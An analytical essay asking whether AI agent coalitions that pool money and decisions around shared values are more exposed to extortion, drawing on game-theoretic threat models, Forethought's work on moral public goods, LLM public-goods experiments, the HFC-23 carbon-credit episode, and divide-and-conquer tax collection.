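# Does pooling around shared values make AI coalitions easier to extort?

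## What extortion is and what a coalition can pool

An AI agent is a software system that makes decisions and takes actions for a principal, such as a person, a company or a charity. Principals often want some of the same things, and their agents can combine money and decisions to get them. Agents that act together in this way form a coalition. Ten agents with small budgets can together buy something that none of them could afford alone. But an outsider can also threaten something that all their principals care about. Does a coalition that pools its resources around shared values suffer more or less extortion than its members would if they acted separately?

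Suppose ten charities each run a conservation budget through an AI agent, and all ten want a particular marsh to survive. A landowner upstream has the legal right to drain it, though doing so would cost her money and earn her nothing. She writes to the agents that she will drain it unless they pay her. Perhaps they should pay. But would she have written if only one charity had cared about the marsh, if the ten had no shared account, or if they had committed beforehand never to pay?

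The marsh example is invented, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, extortion as one form that conflict could take. They expect threats against people and the AI systems that act for them, such as a threat to hack an agent and cut off its resources. They warn that such threats could become easier to make, more common and harder to detect if AI improves cyberattacks faster than it improves defences.

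### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Extortion is threatening to harm someone unless they hand something over, usually when carrying out the threat would also hurt the extorter. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes them using a "default option", roughly what each party would have done if it had simply pursued its own interests. In a trade, both parties change their behaviour and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless the other hands over money, time or some other resource. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it responds to something uncooperative or harmful that the other side did first.

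The landowner's letter is extortion because she would leave the marsh wet if the charities were not involved. If she had been about to drain it to grow wheat, and the charities had offered her more than the wheat would earn to keep it wet, that would have been a trade. If she drained it because the charities had blocked her road, that would be retaliation.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, turns the same idea into conditions on the possible outcomes. The threatener must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome. The target must prefer the default to surrendering. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than dropping it, and worse than never having made it. It must also leave the target worse off than the default. This last condition does the most to distinguish extortion from ordinary bargaining, in which a buyer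 who threatens to walk away and then does so leaves the seller no worse off than before.

Recent work on AI agents relies on the same test. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a business owner, Bob, who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. His rival Alice wants him out of the local market and announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he withdraws. This is a threat of the relevant kind because Alice would otherwise have no interest in buying the advertisements.

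The weakness of the test is that people disagree about the default, often because they gain by disagreeing. The Alignment Forum essay gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. For the Americans, the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. For the Soviets, it was that any country may station missiles on an ally's soil, as the United States had done in Turkey. Similarly, a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures of their meeting seems to be blackmailing them, but could instead be charging for a spoiled picture if the couple had wandered into a shot of something else.

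Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* traces the problem to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. The owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Baumann concedes a similar difficulty. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically extorts anyone selfish enough to walk past by default, yet most people are glad to have the law.

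Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, offers a sharper test, meant for contract and constitutional law. A threat is "contrived" if the threatened act would not have happened in a world where nobody could make the threat. Otherwise it is a warning, which is useful because it gives both sides a chance to agree on something better. One can apply the test without deciding what morality requires. It also identifies contrived threats that simpler versions miss. Suppose that before writing to the charities, the landowner signs a contract that fines her heavily if the marsh is still wet by spring, so that draining it is now in her interest. Elhauge attributes to the economist Thomas Schelling a definition based on the threatener's interests just before the threat, which would make her letter a warning. Under Elhauge's definition it is still a contrived threat, because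 she would never have signed the contract without somebody to threaten. Elhauge's answer seems right for AI systems that may be able to bind themselves in advance.

Even so, Elhauge's test depends on what would have happened otherwise, which an agent reading the landowner's letter cannot observe. The agent can only ask whether the act would benefit the landowner without the payment. The answer is easy in the most common human cases, such as when a gang encrypts a hospital's files and gains nothing unless the hospital pays. Political kidnappings are less clear, because a group that would kill its captives for publicity anyway is partly giving a warning.

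### The threat game

In extortion, the threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, attaches illustrative numbers to the outcomes:

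| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| The target refuses and suffers the threat | −10 | −2 |

If the target gives in, it loses 5 units and the threatener gains them. If it refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A target that considers only this encounter should therefore give in if it thinks the threatener is more likely than not to follow through, because its expected loss from refusing is then more than 5. By the same reasoning, it should never give up more than 10, even if the threat is certain to be carried out.

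Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener 2 worse off and gains it nothing, because the target has already made its choice. A target that expects the threatener to see this will refuse, and a threatener that expects the refusal will not make a threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, Ellsberg called this the built-in implausibility of threats. Yet people do make threats and carry them out, and Clifton mentions several reasons. A threatener who expects to threaten again has a reputation to keep. People in experiments regularly turn down an unfair share of a sum of money, even though they lose money by doing so, which is much like punishing a refusal. And a threatener may be able to commit itself beforehand, so that it no longer has a choice once the target refuses.

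Clifton's table covers that committed case, so it has no row for a threat that the threatener makes and then drops. Two patterns are then stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In one, the threatener threatens and the target pays. In the other, the target would refuse and the threatener makes no threat. The worst outcome, refusal followed by harm, happens when the two sides follow different patterns, with the threatener expecting payment and the target expecting no threat.

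The game derives from the economist Reinhard Selten's 1976 model of a kidnapper bargaining with a hostage's family. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's version move by move before extending it. The kidnapper decides whether to act and names a demand, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper releases or kills the hostage. Selten's kidnapper never has a rational motive to kill, but the threat works because he may do so in anger. The probability of this is a(1 − C/D), where C is the offer, D is the demand and a is a constant between 0 and 1, so it rises as the offer falls further below the demand. The family must therefore decide how much risk to the hostage to accept in exchange for a smaller payment.

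For a coalition the interesting part of Selten's answer is what determines the ransom. The kidnapper does best to name the highest demand that the family will meet in full, which is

D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q),

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and q is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. (A higher q raises the demand because the family expects to get its money back if the police succeed.) If a is one half and q is one fifth, a loss of 10 draws a demand of about 4.2, and a loss of 100 draws one of about 42. The ransom grows in step with how much the target cares. That proportion depends on Selten's particular formula for the kidnapper's anger, so nobody should read it as a forecast, but the direction is hard to avoid in any model where targets compare the payment with the harm.

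### When a threat is worth making

A threatener who does not know whether the target will pay has to gamble. Write p for the chance that the target pays, D for the demand, k for the cost of carrying out the threat and c for the cost of preparing it. If the threatener always follows through on a refusal, the expected gain from a threat is

p × D − (1 − p) × k − c.

This is above zero when

p > (c + k) / (D + k).

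The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of payment above which making the threat is profitable. With Clifton's numbers, D is 5 and k is 2, so if preparation costs nothing, the break-even probability is 2/7, or about 29%. A threatener should therefore go ahead if it expects to collect one time in three, but not if it expects to collect one time in four.

If the demand rises to 50 while the threatener's costs stay the same, the figure falls to 2/52, or about 4%. A threatener could then be refused more than nine times in ten and still profit.

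Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* arrives at nearly the same quantity in a different way. It compares what the threatener stands to gain with what it stands to lose, and suggests as a rule of thumb that extortion works well only if the gain is larger. In Baumann's example, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. The ratio of gain to loss is 2, and if preparing the threat costs nothing, she breaks even when the probability that Bob pays is one in three. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, that probability would have to be five in six. The rule of thumb amounts to requiring a break-even probability below one half.

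The cost of preparing a threat deserves more attention than it gets. Selten's model and Baumann's both set it at zero, although Baumann notes that a high cost would discourage some threats and might lead the remaining threateners to make bigger ones. In Clifton's game, a preparation cost of 1 raises the break-even probability from 29% to 43%, and a cost of 5 or more makes the threat unprofitable even against a target that always pays. With a demand of 50, a cost of 1 raises the probability only from about 4% to about 6%. Hammond and colleagues' warning about cheaper threats also applies here, because a lower preparation cost makes it profitable to threaten smaller targets.

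The formula leaves out punishment and damage to the threatener's reputation, though one can add both to k if they follow only from carrying out the threat, or to c if they follow from making it. It also assumes that every threat is sincere. A pure bluffer, who never follows through, risks only the cost of preparation and breaks even at c/D, which is zero if c is zero. Targets learn to ignore bluffs, which limits bluffing. A threatener also can't raise D at will, because a target will hand over 50 only if it has 50 and stands to lose more than that by refusing.

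### What members can pool

A coalition can be a single target in some respects and several targets in others. Its members can have a shared stake, something they all care about, so that harm to it is a loss to each of them. They can have a common fund, resources from several members that the coalition can spend together, including on a ransom. They can also make a joint decision, binding on all of them, about whether to give in to a threat.

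A shared stake, a common fund and a joint decision can each exist without the others. The ten charities might all love the marsh without ever having heard of one another, in which case they have a shared stake but separate funds and separate decisions. Ten hospitals might pay into one account against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, although none of them cares about the others' records. They have a common fund but no shared stake, and if any hospital may draw on the account as it sees fit, they have no joint decision either. If the charities sign an agreement that none of them will pay a ransom for the marsh, but each keeps its own money, they have a shared stake and a joint decision but no common fund.

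Each kind of pooling changes a different number in the threat game. The stake determines how much a refusal hurts, and the fund limits how much a threatener can realistically demand. The joint decision can raise or lower p, the chance of payment. If each of ten charities would lose 10 if the marsh were destroyed, together they would lose 100, so a demand of 50 could tempt them as a group. No single charity would pay 50 to avoid losing 10, so the landowner can collect only if the charities have some way to combine their money and agree to spend it.

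Calling a coalition "easier to extort" is also vague, because a target's exposure to extortion has three parts: how often others threaten it, how much it pays, and how much harm it suffers when threateners carry out their threats. One part can fall while another rises. In Clifton's game, a target that always pays faces a threat at every opportunity and loses 5 each time, all of it in payments. If it pays only three times in ten, that is still just above the threatener's break-even probability, so the threats continue and the target's average loss rises to 8.5, of which 1.5 is ransom and 7 is harm. If it pays two times in ten, a threatener who knows this makes no threat, and the target loses nothing.

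So a target that resists a little more may pay less but suffer more harm, and the number of threats falls only once resistance passes a certain point. All of this assumes that the threatener can correctly estimate how the target tends to respond, which is doubtful for kidnappers but may be more realistic for AI systems that can inspect one another. A study that counted only ransoms would rate the slightly more resistant target a success and miss the added harm. That mistake would be worse for a coalition with a shared stake, such as a marsh that all its members value, because every member is harmed if the marsh is destroyed.

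### Where the question comes from

Few people have written specifically about extortion of coalitions. Clifton treated extortion as one way powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate, and proposed learning from hostage-taking, ransomware, extortion rackets and nuclear deterrence. He was unsure how much these cases would reveal about AI systems and thought them most relevant where humans still take part in the decisions. This is still uncertain, but nobody has yet measured how often outsiders extort coalitions of AI agents, so the evidence has to come from human cases and from experiments with agents in simpler settings. Baumann asked whether one target would be safer if it split into several that hold the same values, and left the question open. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published by the research organisation Forethought in February 2026, mostly argues for coordination, because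 people who each care a little about the same cause, such as poverty relief or the environment, gain a great deal by funding it together. It also mentions briefly that such coordination might make a group easier to threaten.

There are three views on whether pooling makes a coalition easier to extort. The first is that it does, because a single threat against something all the members value can extract money from every one of them. The second is that pooling makes extortion harder, because members who care about the same thing can resist together and punish whoever threatens it. The third is that pooling alone has little effect, and that exposure depends on how the coalition is committed to responding to threats.

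## The view that pooling makes a coalition a richer target

The members of a coalition often want to fund a moral public good together, meaning something that many people want to exist on moral grounds, such as the relief of poverty abroad or the survival of a forest they will never visit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the idea in his post *Moral public goods* with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Every noble would prefer that all the nobles gave to the peasants, but no noble cares enough about the effect of his own gift to make it. A noble who gives nothing can still enjoy knowing that the peasants are better fed, so each does best if the others pay.

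### What coordination multiplies

Forethought gives a numerical example of what such people gain by acting together. A million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can spend hers on something only she values, such as simulations of herself, or on something they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. She values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations, so if each acts alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

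In this simple model, the gain is the number of people multiplied by the relative value each puts on the shared good, so coordinating changes nothing until the group is large enough. In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion and care about their private projects 5 billion times as much as about the shared good. They spend nothing on the shared good if they can't coordinate and $99 trillion if they can. With fewer than 5 billion people, they would spend nothing on it even with perfect coordination.

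Coordination gives each member more for her money, because every dollar she contributes brings a dollar from everyone else. Someone who would never spend $10 on a marsh by herself may gladly do so if her $10 brings in another $9,990. She has the same incentive whether the $10,000 pays a warden or buys off a landowner who threatens to drain the marsh. This is why Forethought warns that a coordinated group may be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike.

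The view is strongest when applied to Forethought's recommendations. Forethought wants power spread widely, because more people means larger gains from coordination. It also wants governments that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for, because it doubts that voluntary schemes can overcome free-riding, where people enjoy a good but leave others to pay for it. Both would help a threatener, because spreading power adds people who can pay, and a government that can tax them to protect a marsh can usually also tax them to pay off someone who threatens to destroy it.

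### A thousand members and one threat

Suppose 1,000 people would each pay up to $10 to protect something they all value. A threat against it costs $2,000 to prepare and another $500 to carry out if nobody pays. A threatener who can collect from only one person gets at most $10, so the threat isn't worth making. If the members pool their money and decide together how to spend it, the same threat could bring in $10,000. The threatener then breaks even if the chance of being paid is 2,500/10,500, or about 24%.

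| Members sharing a fund | Most it would pay | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | no threat is profitable |
| 200 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 2.5% |

With fewer than 200 members, the coalition is too poor to be worth threatening. With 10,000 members, it could refuse 97 of every 100 demands and still attract threats.

These figures depend on the threatener's costs staying the same as the coalition grows. That is plausible when members share a stake, because draining one marsh hurts everyone who loves it. If each member cared about a different marsh, the landowner would have to drain a thousand of them to put the same pressure on the fund, and her costs would rise along with the ransom.

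But the example probably overstates what a sensible fund would pay, because the fund's money has other uses. If $4,000 would restore another marsh that the members like just as much, they should not pay more than $4,000 for this one, and the break-even probability rises to 56%. Similarly, in Forethought's example, once the million people spend everything on the shared good, they should never give up more than one galaxy to save one galaxy of it. This limit does not apply when someone threatens to create something horrible instead of destroying something good, since the coalition may be unable to make up for that with the resources it has.

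### Free-riding as protection

Without the fund, the landowner writes to 1,000 separate people and asks each for $10, or $10,000 in total. Each of them has a reason to keep her money either way, because the marsh survives without her $10 if enough of the others pay, and her $10 is wasted if too few do.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that "splitting up" might make a target safer, but allows that "joining up" might work better. The reason for splitting up comes from an example in which Alice has a button that destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of one that destroys Bob's $10,000. If she threatens all ten at once, each may refuse to pay in the hope that the others give in and Alice drops the threat. Each must also worry about paying and still losing the money because someone else refused.

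One reason to doubt this view is that Alice could threaten the ten members one at a time, unless the others join in punishing her, a possibility that is part of the opposing view. Baumann suggests ransomware as a possible example. But this danger is greatest when each victim has something of her own to lose. The landowner can't drain the marsh for one member and leave it wet for the rest. If she demands $10 from a single member, she collects at most $10 after spending $2,000 on preparations.

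When people share a value but can't pool money, free-riding leaves their cause short of funds but also gives them some protection from extortion. A coalition that solves the funding problem loses that protection unless it adopts some rule about ransoms to replace it.

### A demand addressed to everyone

A threatener might do the pooling herself. The landowner could demand $10 from each of the 1,000 people on the condition that at least 900 pay. If fewer do, she returns the money and drains the marsh. This is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others do. Charities and crowdfunding sites use the same device. The contract removes the fear of paying for nothing, provided people trust the landowner to return their money.

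It does not remove free-riding. Under a 900-person threshold, a member's payment changes the outcome only if exactly 899 others pay. If more than 899 pay, she could have kept her money and still had the marsh. Forethought models this for good causes, and its condition carries over to ransoms. Let B be what each member would lose with the marsh and t the payment demanded from her. She is willing to pay only if

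P(exactly 899 others pay) × (B − t) ≥ P(at least 900 others pay) × t.

In Forethought's example, a contract succeeds only if at least 90% of 1,000 people sign it, and success would give each of them nine times what she pays. Each person then signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about 33% of the time. There is also a stable outcome in which nobody signs.

The landowner does much worse. If she demands the full $10, B − t is zero, and anyone who sees any chance that 900 others will pay does better to keep their own money. To offer the ninefold return in Forethought's example, she must cut the demand to about $1.11. Even if that succeeded, 900 payments would bring in only $1,000, half of what she spent on preparations. Under the same condition, no other price brings in as much as $400 on average while the threshold stays at 90%.

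A larger group helps an extorter less than it helps a good cause. In Forethought's model, more contributors buy more of the shared good, so everyone's benefit grows with the group. Among 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1% as much as their private projects, a contract goes through 99% of the time. But a threatened marsh worth $10 to each member is still worth $10 to each when 100 million people receive the extorter's letter. Whether they pay then depends on how the payment compares with the loss, and for a large group the payment must be extraordinarily small by comparison. In another of Forethought's cases, 100 million people could each pay $1 for a benefit worth $900, and the contract almost never attracts enough of them.

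To match the case that succeeds 99% of the time, the landowner would have to offer each person a return of 90,000 to one, which means asking for about a hundredth of a cent. If collection costs her nothing, she would still get $10,000 from 90 million payers. With a common fund, the same people might have paid up to $1 billion. Free-riding therefore greatly reduces the ransom, but a very large group can still be worth threatening without a fund.

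She could also insist that all 1,000 people pay. Then nobody can free-ride, because one missing payment means losing the marsh, and each member is better off paying $9 than losing something worth $10. Forethought thinks such contracts are brittle, because a single irrational or misjudged person is enough to make them fail. If each member independently pays with 99% reliability, all 1,000 pay about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% reliability, they all pay 37% of the time, which is more than the 26% the landowner needs to break even on a demand of $9,000.

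A thousand AI agents might be that predictable, even though no thousand people are. Forethought accepts that unanimous contracts might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others can read. Copies of one model with the same instructions may act almost unanimously without a contract, because they tend to make the same choice. The landowner then needs to predict one decision instead of a thousand. These agents could be as exposed to extortion as a coalition with a common fund, even if they had never agreed to anything.

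Forethought also describes an escape that might be easier for AI agents than for people. Someone who expects to be asked to fund a shared good can change their preferences so that they no longer care about it, and leave others to fund it. An agent that stopped caring about the marsh would have no reason to pay the landowner, so she would have no reason to write to it. But this is a poor defence by the agent's original values, because it leaves the marsh with one fewer defender.

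### Do AI agents hold back?

Free-riding can protect AI agents only if they do it, and recent experiments on whether they do have had mixed results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game much like the landowner's conditional demand. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with a probability that the experimenters set. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

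The AI agents were far more willing to pay. When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models tested contributed about a fair share, 20 units each, at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. When the researchers told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, most of the models sharply cut these zero-risk payments. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10%, although a 10% chance of losing 40 units is an expected loss of only 4. Agents like these would likely pay a threatener even if they had no common fund.

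The payments were also fragile. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Huynh and colleagues replaced one agent with Qwen3-235B, a model that usually stopped paying in the last round, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. A ransom demand that needed every agent's share would have failed in the other 19. Some models also contributed less when the other players were generous, which is ordinary free-riding.

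*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found much more free-riding among models trained to reason at length before answering. Seven agents played 15 rounds in which they could contribute tokens to a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so everyone gained if all contributed, but each agent gained more by keeping its own tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and contributed 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

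Those models are now old, and Huynh's team chose cheaper ones that companies might deploy in large numbers, so neither result shows how the most capable agents would behave. Both games also lacked a threatener. The players in Huynh's game faced a lottery, and an agent that pays to avert bad luck might still refuse to pay someone who created the danger on purpose. Even so, the results differ so much between models that a principal would be unwise to rely on free-riding without testing the agents it uses.

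### A fund that paid for the harm

The history of HFC-23 shows how a large amount of money for a shared cause can attract threats. The gas is a waste product of making a refrigerant, and over a century it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under a United Nations scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could destroy the gas and sell the resulting carbon credits to richer countries. According to *China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, a 2011 statement from the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, destroying HFC-23 equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide cost €0.17, and the credit had sold for an average of €12.

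When the European Union and others moved to ban these credits, an official at a Chinese government fund connected with the scheme said that factories would stop burning the gas if the trade ended. EIA, which was campaigning for the ban, called this a climate ransom. The official said that producers could not bear the cost. Elhauge's test is whether the harm would have happened in a world where nobody could make threats. By that test, much of what the official said was a warning rather than a threat, because a factory with no duty to burn the gas saves a little money by releasing it, even if it has no one to threaten.

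But the payments also seem to have increased the amount of gas to burn. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits than in periods when they could. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found a similar pattern in Russia, where the plants they studied generated far more waste gas after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The extra gas existed because somebody would pay to destroy it, which is close to what Elhauge means by a contrived threat.

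Part of the harm followed when the payments stopped. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) used measurements of the air to estimate that emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, while the scheme was paying, and rose to 14,500 in 2014 as it ended. The paper attributed the later part of that rise to new factories that did not destroy all their waste gas and to existing ones that switched off only some of their equipment. After a brief dip, emissions climbed again, although China and India reported destroying nearly all of the gas. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) put the peak at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and 2023 emissions at about 14,000.

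The buyers of carbon credits shared a stake in the climate, but they were not a full coalition. They bought separately, at a market price, under rules that let factories know in advance what they could earn. A coalition of AI agents that decided case by case would be harder to exploit in this way. A coalition that published a standing offer to pay for protecting whatever its members value would be in much the same position as the carbon credit buyers, and its offer could create new dangers as well as prevent existing ones.

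### Who is better off after the threats

Forethought doubts that threats would leave a coordinating group worse off on net by its members' own standards, and it does not conclude that people should avoid coordinating. But it thinks threats might be bad for "downside-focused" agents, who care more about preventing bad outcomes than about bringing about good ones. Such agents risk threats against what they value and get less of the benefit of coordinating. Forethought offers no calculation for either claim, but the case of the 1,000 members can be used to make one.

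Suppose that pooling is worth $30 a year to each member after her costs, and that the coalition receives one threat a year and gives in half the time. That is well above the break-even probability of 24%, so the threats continue. Each threat costs a member $10, either as her share of the payment or as a harm she would have paid $10 to avoid. With one threat a year, pooling still leaves her $20 better off. With three she would gain nothing, and with four she would be worse off than if the coalition had never formed.

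The first claim holds as long as the benefits of pooling exceed the number of threats times the damage each one does. Forethought has some reason for optimism, because each new member can add to the benefits without necessarily increasing the damage a single threat does to each member. But a larger coalition also attracts more threats, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

A member who gets the same $30 of benefit but suffers $50 of harm each time a threatener follows through gains nothing from pooling, because she loses an average of $5 in ransom and $25 in harm. If the harm to her were any greater, pooling would leave her worse off. She would be $20 better off if the coalition always paid, but that would encourage more threats. A member who gets only $3 from what the coalition buys would be $7 a year worse off even if it always paid.

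The imbalance can be far worse on a larger scale. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether bargaining between groups with different values would lead to a good future, points out that many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Some bad things may also take fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. If 99% of all resources went to good ends and 1% to carrying out threats, someone who weighed the two equally would be very pleased, but someone who thought a unit spent on threats did 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good ends did good would rather none of it had existed. Forethought says that it has not looked deeply into the problem and that there is little public writing on it.

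A downside-focused member can't solve this by leaving the coalition. She would no longer pay a share of the ransoms, but the landowner would still have 999 people to collect from, and whenever they refused, she would suffer the same harm as before.

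## The view that pooling makes a coalition harder to extort

So far the 1,000 members could only pay the landowner or refuse her. If they act together, they can also consider how paying will hurt them later, punish her if she drains the marsh, and stop her from dealing with them one at a time. Anyone who thinks pooling protects a coalition relies on at least one of these advantages.

### What a payment costs the other members

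Suppose a gang can lock the files of any one of the 1,000 members. The victim would lose $10, and the gang asks for $8. A member who decides alone will pay, because paying saves her $2. But other gangs may hear that she paid and try the same thing. If each payment leads, on average, to one more demand on a random member, her chance of being the next victim is one in 1,000, so the expected extra cost to her is less than a cent.

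A coalition that decides for all its members must also count the $8 the next victim would pay. Paying then costs $16 to avoid a $10 loss, so the coalition refuses. Even $16 understates the cost, because the second payment leads to a third demand.

Refusing can be the better choice even if payments attract far fewer demands than this. Write L for the loss, D for the demand and r for the average number of new demands that each payment brings. If the coalition always pays, its total cost is D + rD + r²D and so on, which adds up to D/(1 − r) if r is below 1. It does better to refuse when this total is more than L, which means when

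r > 1 − D/L.

With a demand of $8 and a loss of $10, the threshold is 0.2. The coalition should refuse if five payments bring more than one new demand on average, assuming refusals bring none.

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the same reason for the common intuition that one should never give in. Paying $10,000 may end up costing much more if it invites others to attempt extortion. A joint decision ensures that whoever decides also bears that cost.

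This partly answers the view that a coalition is a richer target. Having more to lose is not in itself a reason to pay, because if a threat against a shared stake multiplies both the demand and the loss by 1,000, the ratio D/L and the threshold stay the same.

But a threatener can respond by asking for less. If the gang demands only $4, the threshold rises to 0.6, and a coalition that expects one new demand for every two payments should pay. Counting the harm to other members therefore lowers ransoms, but it rules them out only if each payment brings at least one new demand. The argument also depends on whether other threateners hear about the payment and whether the coalition can estimate r, which is hard even for kidnapping, despite decades of cases to study.

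### Retaliating together

Baumann suggests that overlapping values might make threats less feasible if the people who share those values can retaliate effectively. A target's safety depends on how much its values overlap with those of powerful agents, not just on how many agents have exactly the same values. A small charity that protects a marsh might be quite safe if the government also values the marsh.

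In Baumann's earlier example, Alice has a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Suppose Bob can retaliate with a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button effectively destroys $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his. This raises her break-even probability from one in three to five in seven.

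The 1,000 members can do the same to the landowner. She spends $2,000 on preparations and another $500 if she drains the marsh, and she hopes to collect $10,000. Suppose the members could together cost her $40,000, perhaps by refusing to buy anything from her farm, and would do so if she carried out the threat. Her break-even probability would be

(2,000 + 40,500) / (10,000 + 40,500),

or about 84%, compared with about 24% without retaliation. No member could do this alone.

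Joint retaliation protects members best when a threatener approaches them separately, because she can gain only what one member has but risks punishment from all of them. Suppose the gang spends $1 preparing an attack on one member's files and would spend another $1 carrying it out. If it demands $8, it breaks even when the member has a 22% chance of paying. If the whole coalition would respond to an attack with $100 of retaliation, that chance has to be 94%. If the members lose $1 for every $2 they inflict, as Bob does, retaliating costs them $50, or 5 cents for each of 1,000 members. They can keep the rest of their money separate, so the coalition can have this protection without the large common fund that makes it worth threatening.

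Baumann also considers a target that punishes the threat itself, even if the threatener never carries it out. A punishment of $8,000, added to the landowner's preparation costs, would bring her costs to the full $10,000 and make her threat unprofitable even against a coalition that always paid. It would also deter bluffers, who have nothing to fear from retaliation that comes only after a threat is carried out. But the members will punish her for the letter whatever she does next, so the punishment gives her no reason to spare the marsh. The members would also have to distinguish threats from warnings, or they would punish a landowner who honestly wrote that she was about to plant wheat.

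Some threateners would be harmed by carrying out their threats even if nobody retaliated. If the landowner is fond of the marsh and losing it would be as bad for her as losing $5,000, her break-even probability is about 48% without any retaliation. Baumann sees this as a weak argument for persuading more people to share one's values. But extorters are also more likely to attack a value that many people hold.

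### Divide and conquer

A threatener can sometimes extract more from several separate targets than from one, even if she is too weak to harm them all. Suppose the gang demands $8 each from two of the members, Maria and Tom. Each would lose $10 in an attack, but the gang has time to attack only one of them. If it will choose at random among those who refuse, both can refuse, because an even chance of losing $10 is better than paying $8 for certain.

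Now suppose the gang announces an order. If Maria refuses, it will attack her, and it will attack Tom only if she pays and he does not. Maria would certainly lose $10 by refusing, so she pays. Tom can work out that she will pay and that he would be the only one refusing, so he pays too. The gang collects $16, although it could have done at most $10 of damage. If Maria and Tom decided jointly, they would refuse. Even if the gang then attacked Maria, Tom could give her $5, and both would be better off than if they had paid.

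The example is a small version of a model in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024). They show that a government able to collect by force from only a few people may find that nobody pays, because the risk to each person is small. If it ranks everyone and announces the ranking, the people at the top pay, those just below them see that they are next, and in theory everyone pays. But people in laboratory experiments rarely reason more than two or three steps ahead, so the researchers proposed threatening a small group, waiting for its members to pay, and then moving on to the next.

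They tested this with a district of Lima, Peru, on 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes. To make its threats believable, the district gave only about 400 people at a time a firm deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would take the money from their bank accounts. It treated a control group as usual. Over five months the district seized money about equally often in both groups (533 times against 531), but collected 9.2% more from the first group. Correcting for a few large payments reduces the gain to 7.5%. These people owed the money, and the district usually collects most of its taxes in the end, so the result is weak evidence of how much a gang could extort this way. But it does show that a threatener can gain by putting its threats in order, even if it can't carry out any more of them.

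Economists have studied the same problem in settings where one party makes separate deals with many others. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) covers a range of cases in which each deal affects people who have not signed one. For example, a monopolist may pay buyers to promise never to buy from a rival. Each signature makes a rival less likely to enter the market, so the remaining buyers gain less by holding out and will accept a smaller payment. Other examples include employment contracts in which workers promised not to join a union. Because the party offering the deals gains by making refusal less attractive, it may strike deals that leave everyone, taken together, worse off.

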